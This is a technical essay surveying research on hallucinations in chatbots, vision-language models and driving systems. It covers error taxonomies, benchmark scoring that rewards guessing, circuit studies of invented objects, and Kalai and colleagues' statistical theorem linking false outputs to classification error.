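Kim and colleagues sort errors by how the model behaves when asked again. They ask each question in up to 30 rewordings that add no hints, with several instructions about how to answer and five settings for choosing tokens. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

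If no version produces the right answer and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call the error a confabulation. This is narrower than the usual meaning, so "persistent confabulation" is a clearer name. If no version produces the right answer but at least one produces something like "I don't know", they class the question as expressed uncertainty and do not count it as hallucination.

This test can misclassify a missing fact as a semantic illusion if one of the model's guesses happens to be right. For example, someone guessing a birthday at random in each of the 450 attempts (30 rewordings, three instructions and five settings) would have a 71% chance of being right at least once. A model is less likely to succeed by luck, because its attempts are far from independent and most trivia questions have more than 365 possible answers. Luck is also unlikely to explain the typical semantic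 illusion, for which about 13% of the rewordings worked with Llama 3.1 8B and 17% with Gemma 3 12B. For routine use, Kim and colleagues recommend about ten rewordings and little or no randomness, which would reduce the random guesser's chance of finding the right birthday to about 3%.

They used these labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the same two models. They labelled the questions twice, and the second time they added an instruction that included "If uncertain, say: I don't know". The table gives the share of errors in each class and the average results for the seven methods that estimate uncertainty:

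| | Semantic illusion | Persistent confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, without the added instruction | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Share of errors, with it | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Errors missed, without it | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, with it | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected, without it | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected, with it | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

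The clearest result is that these methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but under 4% of the persistent confabulations. Only methods that supplied outside information did much better on the confabulations, correcting about 20%. The definitions alone don't explain the gap, because the methods saw only the original question and some of them don't use rewording at all. *HACK* (2025) had already reported a similar split, in which steering a model's internal state reduced errors when the model had the relevant knowledge but not when it lacked it.

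The detectors were most likely to flag expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues conclude that existing methods mostly measure something other than hallucination. That is probably too strong, because they label questions, not individual replies. A model might confidently answer "June 14" to the original question and "I don't know" to one rewording, and the question would count as expressed uncertainty. A detector that flagged "June 14" would be correct. There may be many such cases, because most of the questions in this class were classed as persistent confabulation before the researchers added the instruction. Without the instruction, the class contains only 2% of the errors. The detectors' miss rates also varied widely, with standard deviations above 20 percentage points for every miss rate in the table.

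The results suggest that detection methods should be matched to the type of error. Methods that look for doubt in the wording of an answer were the worst at finding persistent confabulations, which express no doubt. Of the methods that estimate uncertainty, those that use the network's internal state were the best at finding them.

Kim and colleagues also audited 91 papers on text with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Another 40% counted any factual error as hallucination, 21% used the term for a failure to follow a source document, and 4% used it for an inconsistency within one response. The researchers then surveyed 24 people who had been first author on such a paper. All but one thought papers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so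 in their own work.

So even among language models, false outputs do not all share a mechanism at the level of the learned computation. Training a model to refuse works well on errors about unfamiliar subjects and badly on errors about familiar ones. Rewording the question can recover only facts that the model has learned. The number of mechanisms is unclear because the researchers' categories overlap. For example, a wrong birthplace for Obama could be both an associated error and a semantic illusion, if another wording produced "Honolulu". Anyone claiming that chatbots fail in the same way as cars or speech recognisers therefore has to specify which chatbot error they mean. The best candidate for a shared mechanism is probably the invented birthday, where the model gives a specific answer despite having almost no evidence.

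### Error rates in late 2026

The best current models recall far more facts than the small models used in most of these experiments, but they differ greatly in how often they abstain when they can't recall one. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a set of independent leaderboards, includes a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on it, at 79%. The test's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have refused or admitted ignorance. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, at 4%.

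A model can achieve a low rate without knowing much, by abstaining from almost every question. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, ranks third at 8%. Conversely, *Behold Mythos!* reports that the earlier Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but only 15th for avoiding wrong answers.

AA-Omniscience's net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 44 points and Claude Fable 5.1 43. Fable 5.1 had answered 67% of the questions correctly. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable 5.1 answered about 24% wrongly and abstained on about 9%, so it gave a wrong answer to roughly three quarters of the questions it didn't get right. Under this scoring, a guess raises the score on average only if it has more than a 50% chance of being right,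 so guessing an unknown birthday lowers the score on average.

Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than the earlier Mythos 5 on closed-book questions, which a model must answer without looking anything up. It gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score is slightly lower.

These rates describe recall from training, so they can't be applied to a chatbot that searches the web. If a local newspaper once printed Edna Marlowe's birthday, a search might find it, though the model could still misread the page or confuse her with another Edna Marlowe. If no page gives the date, the model can still write "June 14".

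## Models that describe objects missing from the image

A vision-language model can describe objects that aren't in the picture it receives with the user's question. It has the relevant evidence, unlike a chatbot asked for Edna Marlowe's birthday when the date was missing from its training text. Because a vision-language model does both the perceiving and the writing, researchers can change one part, leave the other alone and check whether the false output goes away. Their results show that both parts cause errors, and that how much each contributes depends on the question and the model's design.

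### From picture to words

Most vision-language models have three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A small network called a projector converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes the converted patches and the user's question together and writes an answer one token at a time.

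Other designs convert pictures into tokens from the same vocabulary as the words, so one network can process both. They replace the numbers for each patch with the nearest entry in a learned list, called a codebook. Because of this rounding, called vector quantisation, a small change in the picture can switch a patch to an unrelated entry.

A user can ask a yes/no question about an image or request a caption. Answering "yes" takes one token, but a detailed caption can run to more than a hundred words, and each word influences the ones after it.

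### The missing knife

Suppose a photo shows a kitchen counter with a chopping board, a sliced tomato and a steel spoon, but no knife. The model writes that a knife is lying next to the board. The encoder may have lost the detail that distinguishes the spoon from a knife. Or the encoder may have kept that detail, but the language model's prior outweighed it, because captions that mention chopping boards and sliced tomatoes often mention knives too. Or the user may have suggested the knife by asking what the knife was lying on.

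A formula that Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026) use in *When Visual Signals Mislead* helps to compare the first two explanations. Written without their logarithms, it is

odds of "yes" = odds before the picture × support from the picture

The last factor is the probability of the picture if there is a knife, divided by its probability if there isn't. If the prior favours a knife by 4 to 1 and the picture counts against one by 3 to 1, the odds of a knife are 4 to 3, a probability of 57%. If the prior is even but the encoder makes the spoon look like a knife, so that the picture favours a knife by 4 to 3, the model also answers "yes" with 57% confidence. Baker and Kanade's method for enlarging faces also multiplied a prior by a likelihood.

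Researchers can separate these cases by training a simple classifier on the encoder's output to test whether that output distinguishes spoons from knives. But a classifier may find information that the model doesn't use, as with Whisper's decoder states. Researchers can also replace the photo with a blank grey one, or ask a neutral question such as what is on the counter.

Removing the prior altogether would be a mistake. If a black handle sticks out from behind a loaf, "knife" is a sensible guess. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that suppressing the prior can remove useful inferences like this one when an image is ambiguous.

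### Two standard tests

CHAIR is an automated test that compares the objects a caption mentions with a list of what the picture shows. One score is the share of object mentions that are invented, and another is the share of captions with at least one invented object. A caption that names the board, the tomato, the spoon and a knife that isn't in the picture scores 25% on the first, and the whole caption counts as one with an invented object on the second. A model can improve both scores by writing shorter captions.

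POPE consists of yes/no questions such as "Is there a knife in the image?", and the right answer is "yes" for half of them. In its hardest version, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside those in the picture. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that each answer is a single token, so POPE can't detect errors that build up over a caption.

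Many of POPE's labels are also wrong. In *DASH*, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) checked 137 questions on which, according to the labels, Google's PaliGemma had reported an absent object. The object was there in 25.5% of the pictures, and another 22.6% were ambiguous, so only about half were clear errors by the model. Models now answer "no" correctly on about 96% of POPE's absent objects, which leaves little room to measure progress.

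### Is the detail in the encoder's output?

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *NoLan* that the prior causes most of these errors. They tested LLaVA-1.5's encoder alone on POPE questions that the model had answered wrongly, by measuring how well each picture matched a phrase such as "a photo of a knife". The encoder answered 83% of these questions correctly.

However, LLaVA can miss real objects as well as invent absent ones. The precision and recall in the same experiment imply that about 82% of these errors were missed objects. When the object was absent, the encoder test was right only about 15% of the time. The encoder may therefore have contributed to many of the invented objects, although the test may simply have reported matches too often.

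Ren and colleagues also found that removing the picture changed the model's output probabilities less when its answer was wrong. A larger LLaVA model answered "seven" when shown a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, and gave the same answer with no picture. Either a strong prior or an image encoder that passed on too little information would produce this pattern.

Pictures with false colours provide better evidence for the prior. Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, gave ten models 493 pictures of things like blue bananas. InternVL2 ended up favouring the usual colour for 42% of the pictures, and LLaVA-OneVision for only 4%. A simple classifier could extract the true colour from the models' early layers about equally well whether the final answer was right or wrong. When the researchers swapped in the internal state from a normal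 picture, 60% to 84% of the answers changed to the usual colour, nearly always because of the image tokens. So the true colour reached the language model, but in the failures the prior outweighed it. This may not explain why models describe a missing object, such as a knife, because its absence doesn't conflict with the prior as obviously as a banana's blue colour does.

*Beyond Language Priors* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the image encoder contributes to these errors. Adding noise, lowering the resolution or using a weaker encoder reduced POPE accuracy from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2%. A better encoder raised accuracy to 86.4%, which removed about one error in seven. This improvement is more informative than the declines, because any theory predicts that worse pictures cause more errors. Xu and colleagues could also flip correct answers with tiny changes to the picture,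 much like adversarial attacks on image classifiers.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the language prior drives false answers by replacing the images with grey pictures. They used 10,791 questions about colour, material and condition for which the right answer was "no", such as whether a denim jacket was leather. The model's responses to the grey pictures predicted its false "yes" answers with 58.5% to 59.0% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for always making the same guess. They conclude that the language prior doesn't drive these errors. That conclusion is a bit too broad, because a grey picture also removes the rest of the scene, such as the board and the tomato that made a knife seem likely in the kitchen example. The test rules out only expectations that come from the question itself.

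### Searching for pictures that fool a model

DASH looks for whole groups of similar pictures that cause the same false answer. For each of 380 kinds of object, a language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might fool a vision-language model without containing the object. In one version of the method, an image generator also turns each description into a picture and adjusts it to minimise

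−ln *p*(yes) − ln(1 − *q*)

Here *p*(yes) is the probability that the model outputs "yes", meaning the object is present, and *q* is the confidence of a separate object detector. The second term stops the generator from simply drawing the object.

A program then searches a collection of billions of real pictures for ones that resemble these descriptions or generated images. DASH keeps those for which the model answers "yes" and the detector finds almost no sign of the object, then retrieves 50 similar pictures for each to check that the error is systematic. Across PaliGemma and two versions of LLaVA-NeXT, it found more than 19,000 groups containing over 950,000 pictures. People checked 10 pictures for each object from one run and found that 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous.

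Some errors follow familiar associations. PaliGemma reported ptarmigans, a kind of mountain bird, on empty mountainsides. Such errors look like the shortcuts image classifiers learn, for example using grass to recognise cows. Others are harder to explain. PaliGemma reported leopards in pictures of beads, possibly because "leopard beads" exist, and a LLaVA-NeXT model reported dams in pictures of cartoon frogs and bare feet.

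Augustin and colleagues also tried 11 wordings of the question. The two LLaVA-NeXT models still answered "yes" about 80% of the time on average. PaliGemma averaged 72%, but its rate was only 31% for one wording that resembled a question from its training. So the wording usually mattered little. But every version named the object, so the test can't measure how often the models would have mentioned it unprompted.

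DASH searches for failures, so its totals show that POPE misses many but not how common failures are. On a new test made from pictures in which two other models had reported absent objects, the newer PaliGemma 2 correctly answered "no" for 40.9% of the absent objects, compared with 97.3% on POPE. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored 76.7% on the new test.

### Finding the invented words in a caption

Many researchers assumed that a model attends less to the picture when it invents an object. In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) found that this pattern can come from averaging across positions in the caption. In LLaVA-1.5's captions for 5,000 photographs, the model attended more to the picture overall when it named real objects than when it named invented ones. But when the researchers compared words at the same position in a caption, attention to the picture was usually as high or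 higher for invented objects.

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when the data are split into groups. Suppose words for real objects get an attention score of 10 when they come early and 4 when they come late, while words for invented objects get 11 and 5. If 80% of real objects come early but only 20% of invented ones do, the average score is 8.8 for real objects and 6.2 for invented ones, even though invented objects score higher at both positions.

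HaloProbe therefore makes two estimates of the probability that an object is real. One, *f*, comes mainly from the model's internal signals, and the other, *g*, from the word's position and how often the caption repeats it. It combines them as

*fg* / (*fg* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *g*))

Suppose the internal signals alone give a 40% probability that a "knife" in the description is really in the image. Combining this with the share of objects that are real at that position in the text gives a probability of 86% if the share is 90%, and 50% if it is 60%.

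HaloProbe classified 90.0% of object mentions in LLaVA-1.5's captions correctly, compared with a little over 84% for calling every object real. When GPT-5 deleted the objects that HaloProbe flagged, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 51.6% to 17.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 24.8% to 12.2% for the newer Qwen3-VL. A score that also rewards mentioning real objects barely changed, so the method didn't work just by deleting real objects along with invented ones.

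When HaloProbe did not use repetition and position in the caption, almost twice as many captions still described missing objects after its corrections. This suggests that errors accumulate as the model writes. However, captions tend to start with the largest and clearest objects, so the later ones may instead be harder to recognise.

### Looking for one circuit

If invented objects had a single internal cause, the same components should produce them in different models. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked for such components in five models, none of which uses a codebook. They scrambled the image tokens, restored one component at a time to its normal state and measured the effect on the answer. Some components affected the answer more when the model was right, and others when it invented an object.

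Weakening the components linked to invented objects reduced false "yes" answers by 40% to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points. The same change reduced errors about relations between objects in three of the five models, but errors about attributes mostly remained. The components lay at roughly similar depths in all five models, but their detailed layout differed even between two sizes of the same model.

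During errors, the components that normally carried information from the picture supported the false answer. Liu and colleagues think the prior had taken them over. An encoder that mistook a spoon for a knife would produce the same pattern, so the experiment doesn't show which part caused the errors. Liu and colleagues also cite work that traced errors suggested by the user's prompt to particular attention heads in three models, so a leading question can cause errors too.

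Hegde, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hallucinations Live*, compared 25 models and found a shared circuit only in some of those that use codebooks. In these models, the first layer directs a lot of attention to the image tokens, and disturbing the image causes a large early change that persists into later layers. Five existing models and five that the researchers made themselves met all the criteria.

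One experiment tested whether the codebook was responsible by training two new projectors on the same 50,000 captioned pictures, with LLaVA-1.6's encoder and language model kept fixed. The model with a codebook developed the circuit and answered "yes" to 85.5% of POPE questions, while the one without it answered "yes" to 13.7%. The correct figure is 50%, so neither model was good. The comparison shows that a codebook can create the circuit, but not that it always makes models invent objects. One smaller codebook pushed the answers towards "no".

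The researchers then removed the output of the first layer's attention, and "yes" answers from a model called Liquid fell from 78% to 0%. Liquid had stopped inventing objects only because it had stopped responding to the picture, and every caption it wrote was now empty. A speech recogniser that never outputs a word avoids insertions in the same way. Hegde and colleagues therefore require a model's preference for "yes" over "no" to keep varying between pictures and to stay clearly higher when the object is present, and Liquid did not meet this requirement.

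Another model, VILA-U, passed, with the share of invented objects in its captions falling from 10.3% to 7.1%. The captions were also half as long, but cutting the original captions to the same length lowered the share only to 9.5%, so most of the improvement did not come from shorter captions. DoLA, a competing method that adjusts the output probabilities, did better on POPE but barely improved the captions. So even within one model, false "yes" answers and invented objects in captions can respond to different fixes.

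The circuit is not found in every model. Removing the same layer's attention had almost no effect on the original LLaVA-1.6, and it cut Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on POPE by 34 points.

### Cars that describe the road

Some newer driving systems, called vision-language-action models, write a description or a reason, such as "stop for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and produce a path for the car. If the model invents the pedestrian and the path is based on the text, the error could cause a new kind of phantom braking.

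The reasoning a driving model states often has little effect on the path it takes. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models by rewriting their reasoning while keeping the camera images the same. Even in the most sensitive case, reversing the stated decision moved the path only 19% as much as blanking the cameras did. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-1.5 ended up on the side it had stated, left or right, in only 71 of 155 scenes. AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202, but changing the meaning of its text had little effect on its path, so the two probably agree because both depend on the same inputs.

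The descriptions themselves did depend on the images. When the researchers erased an object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, the model's new reasoning no longer mentioned it. But these objects were in the original images, so the test doesn't show how often the models describe objects that aren't there.

Driving models can also plan from priors instead of the image. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), Song, Huai and colleagues trained driving models on about 50,000 examples. A model given only text about the car's route, speed and past movement planned at least as well as one that also used images and written reasoning. Common tests can hide this reliance. About 78.6% of the questions in one driving set have the answer "going straight", so a model can score well without any image (*Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*,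 2025). In *CausalDriveBench* (2026), Chembu, Rao and colleagues found no correlation across models between answering questions about a scene correctly and predicting the right path.

Some engineers want to make the car's path follow its stated decision. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes a system that converts the decision into a code for the planner, which reduced disagreements between words and path to 1.8%. The paper also reports that without such a link, the path is usually more accurate than the words. A close link makes the explanation match what the car does, but it also makes the car act on false descriptions. Without the link, the system may confidently give a false explanation for a bad decision, as *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns.

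### How much of the error is perceptual

The most direct comparison comes from DASH, where Augustin and colleagues swapped one part at a time and tested the models on the same pictures, which had fooled PaliGemma:

| Part changed | False "yes" answers | Real objects recognised, on other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Language model in LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna → Llama 3) | 49% → 26% | 87% → 81% |
| Encoder in Prismatic (CLIP → SigLIP) | 60% → 44% | 83% → 77% |

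Both changes made the models somewhat less likely to answer "yes", but false "yes" answers fell much more than correct ones. Changing the language model reduced false answers more for the same drop in correct ones. Which change helps more could easily differ with other encoders or language models.

These figures can't be turned into shares that add up to 100%, because the prior and the evidence multiply. In the kitchen example, the prior favoured a knife by 4 to 1 and the picture counted against it by 3 to 1. The answer would have changed to "no" with a weaker prior of 2 to 1, or with a better encoder that strengthened the evidence to 5 to 1, so the whole error could be attributed to either part.

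Perception and generation contribute different amounts to errors in different tasks. Perception probably accounts for most errors about materials and many of those in poor light. In *LLMs Can Check Their Own Results to Mitigate Hallucinations in Traffic Understanding*, Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) found that three models did better on street images taken by day than on those taken at dawn, dusk or night. Generation is the main cause when a model calls a blue banana yellow, and it probably accounts for many of the absent objects mentioned late in long captions. When a model is asked only whether an ordinary object is present, both contribute substantially, and the experiments so far don't show which contributes more.

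## The case for one shared cause

The argument that all these failures share a cause has an informal version, based on how neural networks work in general, and a mathematical version, based on how they learn from data. The mathematical version is much stronger. It covers some misclassifications as well as invented facts, but few of the reasons a car might brake with no obstacle ahead.

### "The same principles"

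Missy Cummings, the engineer who likens phantom braking to chatbot errors, argued informally for a shared cause in a 2023 article for IEEE Spectrum. She wrote that the AI in vehicles rests on "the same principles as ChatGPT". A language model predicts the next word based on its training text, and a car's software predicts what is ahead based on labelled training images. Both are less reliable when conditions differ from their training data.

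In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), a September interview, Cummings named a more specific cause. She said a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time because "neural nets are nondeterministic by design". In her view, this makes generative AI creative and also makes its performance unpredictable.

Randomness can't be the shared cause. A trained object detector performs a fixed series of calculations. Given the same image twice, it returns the same objects with the same scores, apart from tiny rounding differences that matter only if a score is almost exactly at the detection threshold. A language model's network also performs fixed calculations. Only the choice of tokens is random, and always choosing the most likely token still produces invented birthdays for people.

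In her 2023 article, Cummings compared a car that behaves differently as the sun moves with a chatbot whose reply changes when the user reorders the words. Both systems, like image classifiers, are sensitive to small changes in their input. This is a real similarity, but it isn't randomness. The car's behaviour can look random to its driver because the camera never records exactly the same image twice.

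The idea of guessing from training data holds up better. Cummings's best example is a Cruise robotaxi that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. According to Cruise, its software had used the dimensions of an ordinary bus to estimate where the rear was, and had rejected laser measurements that correctly detected it. The software's prior expectation outweighed the evidence, as also happens when a vision-language model calls a blue banana yellow.

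However, these systems also guess from training data when they are right. A detector that correctly reports a lorry in fog has inferred it from a few grey pixels and many training images. A theory of false outputs therefore has to explain which guesses will be wrong.

### Telling true text from false

Kalai and colleagues asked whether a language model trained only on true text would still write false text. A model that always outputs "I don't know" would not, and neither would one that only copies out its training documents. But pretraining rewards a model for matching the probability distribution its training text is drawn from, which includes text the model hasn't seen, and both of these models match it badly.

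Let *X* be a finite set of plausible texts, made up of a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors. The model assigns a probability to every text in *X*. Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the texts in *E*. The source of the training text produces only valid texts.

Kalai and colleagues then construct a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the same source as the training text, and half are errors drawn evenly from *E*. The task is to tell which are which. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test, by labelling a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*| and "error" otherwise, where |*E*| is the number of texts in *E*. If errᵢᵢᵥ is the share of items that this classifier gets wrong, then

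err ≥ 2 errᵢᵢᵥ − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

So a model whose probabilities don't separate true texts from false ones will generate false ones, provided that the last two terms are small.

Suppose *X* contains only the 365 possible statements of Edna Marlowe's birthday, and the training data does not include the true one. The model gives each statement a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier labels them all as errors. It is wrong about only the true half of the test, which makes errᵢᵢᵥ 50%. Here *δ* is zero, so the theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

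The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more wrong answers than right ones. For a true-or-false question it equals 1, and the theorem gives no information.

The term *δ* measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model outputs texts above the threshold and how often the training source produces them. Suppose that 5% of the source's texts about Marlowe are "I don't know" and the rest give her birthday, but the model always outputs "I don't know". The model makes no errors. Its errᵢᵢᵥ is 47.5%, because it gives the true birthday no probability, but *δ* is 95%, because it abstains 100% of the time instead of 5%. The right-hand side of the inequality is then slightly below zero. A model can therefore avoid errors by abstaining far more often than abstentions appear in its training text.

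Pretraining works against this. If a model outputs texts above the threshold too often, multiplying all their probabilities by a factor slightly below 1 and rescaling the rest will reduce the cross-entropy loss. Kalai and colleagues show that *δ* is exactly the rate at which the loss changes as this factor moves away from 1. Training should therefore leave *δ* small in any network flexible enough to make this adjustment.

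The proof splits the texts at the threshold. The classifier's mistakes above the threshold are false texts. Each makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, but the model outputs it with a probability of more than 1/|*E*|, which is over twice that share. The mistakes below the threshold are true texts, and twice their share of the test equals the probability that the source produces a text below the threshold. The model must produce such texts with the same probability, to within *δ*. True texts below the threshold make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of all the model's output, because there are at most |*V*| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|. The rest of its output below the threshold must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

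### Facts that appear only once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound that depends mainly on the training data. They assume that each question has one right answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions, and that "I don't know" is also valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples that answer a question no other example answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability,

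err ≥ sr − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *N* is the number of training examples, and |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to each question.

Suppose there are 100 million training examples about birthdays and 20% are singletons. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is 0.5%. The third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or about 1.5%. The error rate is therefore at least about 18% minus *δ*. With only a million examples, the third term rises to 11.8% and the lower bound falls to about 7.7% minus *δ*. The bound falls because the proof gives a weaker guarantee with less data, not because less data makes a model more accurate.

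The model may well have memorized the facts that appear only once in its training data, but their number can be used to estimate how many facts are missing from that data. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a collector nets 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, if a fifth of the birthday examples are about people whose birthday appears only once, about a fifth of future birthday questions from the same source will be about people missing from the training data.

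The bound is also close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen. For everyone else it abstains as often as the training source does, and otherwise picks a date at random. In the example with 100 million birthdays, its error rate would be at most about 20.1%.

This theory makes testable predictions. Models should rarely err on national capitals, which appear repeatedly in training text, but should often err on dates that appear in only one obituary. Kalai and colleagues report that language models rarely get capitals wrong, and they cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the link between errors and facts that appear only once in training text.

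Invented book and article references are harder to explain this way. Most publications appear in several places, such as journal websites, CVs and other papers' bibliographies, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet language models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing such information.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also attributes other errors to poor models. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. It received the word as four tokens, not eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. An older example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out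 of", so it can't choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind" in both cases. If both openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

These errors need different remedies. A larger context window would fix the trigram model's mistake, but no change of architecture would supply a birthday missing from the data. Kalai and colleagues add further causes, including false training text, unfamiliar questions and problems that are too hard to compute. All of them can raise errᵢᵢᵥ. In the 2025 preprint, they wrote that hallucinations "originate simply as errors in binary classification". That is misleading if it suggests a single cause, because the theorem connects two error rates, each of which can be high for several reasons.

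### Rewards for guessing

The bound describes pretrained language models before any further training. Later training can reduce errors by teaching a model to abstain, which makes it less calibrated in the sense of *δ*. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system would never confabulate if it answered only from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". They argue that language models still confabulate partly because of how developers score them.

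Most tests count only the percentage of right answers, so even a wild guess scores better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found only one that gave any credit for abstaining, and it gave little.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini, even though it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

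Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors on four leading models of the time. Each model answered every question twice, then abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%, but right answers fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the method.

This shows that the scoring favours guessing, but it doesn't show how much of today's confabulation the scoring caused, because the researchers didn't train models under different scoring rules. Developers can also resist the incentive. Google's Gemini 4 models now rarely give a wrong answer on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test when they could have abstained.

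The usual score for image classifiers, the percentage of pictures labelled correctly, rewards guessing in much the same way. Word error rate, which is used to score speech recognisers, rewards guessing only when someone has spoken. Leaving out an unclear word counts as one error (a deletion), and so does guessing it wrongly (a substitution), but a correct guess adds no error. When nobody has spoken, every word in the transcript counts as an error (an insertion), so the score discourages invented sentences. However, standard speech tests contain too little wordless sound for this penalty to matter much.

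Even if accuracy scores are a major reason why chatbots confabulate, they can't be why cars brake for shadows. An unnecessary stop and a missed pedestrian both count against a car's designers, and a moving car has no neutral way to abstain, since driving on is also a decision.

### From birthdays to pictures, sounds and roads

Image classifiers do fall under part of the theory. When each question has exactly one right answer among *C* choices, Kalai and colleagues prove that

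err ≥ 2(1 − 1/*C*) × opt

Here opt is the lowest error rate on the Is-It-Valid test that any model of the same type could achieve at any threshold. For an image classifier, the picture is the question and the labels are the choices. The factor in front of opt is 1 with two labels and 1.998 with ImageNet's 1,000. The formula has no *δ* term, so the result holds whether or not the classifier is calibrated.

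The error rate in this formula is the total probability the classifier assigns to wrong labels. A classifier that gives a picture's correct label a probability of 60% would have an error rate of 40% on that picture, even though its top label is correct. To apply the theorem to a classifier that always returns its top label, we can treat that label as having a probability of 100%.

Kalai and colleagues imagine labelling photographs of pets with the animals' birthdays, a case where errors in vision and language do share a statistical cause. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no algorithm could learn the birthdays, because nothing in a photograph reveals them. Guessing Edna Marlowe's birthday is hopeless for the same reason. But most misclassifications aren't like this. A picture of a sidewinder usually contains information about the species, even if the network doesn't use it.

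The requirement of exactly one right answer also excludes many real pictures, such as those in ImageNet that show objects from several classes. It excludes pictures of the Denison barb too, because none of the 1,000 labels is right. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the misclassification that most resembles an invented birthday, in which the system gives a specific answer when it should give none. Kalai and colleagues also assume that the questions come from the same source as the training examples. That excludes pictures altered by an attacker and most pictures of cows on beaches, although they expect unfamiliar inputs to make error rates even higher.

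Speech recognition fits a more general version of the theorem, which covers responses to a prompt, with the recording as the prompt and the transcript as the response. For a recording of traffic, the valid response is an empty transcript, and a vast number of other responses are wrong. But the theorem assumes error-free training text, and Whisper's training data contained captions that nobody spoke. Those errors probably explain "thanks for watching" better than missing facts do. The right response to wordless sound is also the same for every such recording, so a recogniser can learn it from examples, unlike an arbitrary fact.

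A detector's list of objects could also count as a response to an image, but detectors usually score each candidate object separately and don't assign a probability to the whole list. Someone would have to choose how to combine the scores before err and *δ* could be defined. The theorem doesn't apply to a radar echo from a guard rail or a wrong speed limit in a map, because neither error comes from fitting a model to data. It also doesn't cover a planner that brakes too hard for a real cyclist, since the braking may be a mistake even if no statement is false.

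Kalai and colleagues invented the Is-It-Valid test for their proof. No product performs it, and it includes errors drawn with equal probability, which no real user would supply. It is easy to confuse with ordinary image recognition because both are classification tasks. The theorem, however, compares a model's rate of false statements with the same model's performance on this artificial test. A language model's failure to recall birthdays therefore implies nothing about how often a camera mistakes a shadow for a car.

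One model may invent a birthday because a familiar name suppressed its default refusal, and another because it answers every question by default. The theorem can't distinguish these cases because it assumes no particular architecture. It also can't explain why masking some of the attention heads in the decoder removed most of the text Whisper invented.

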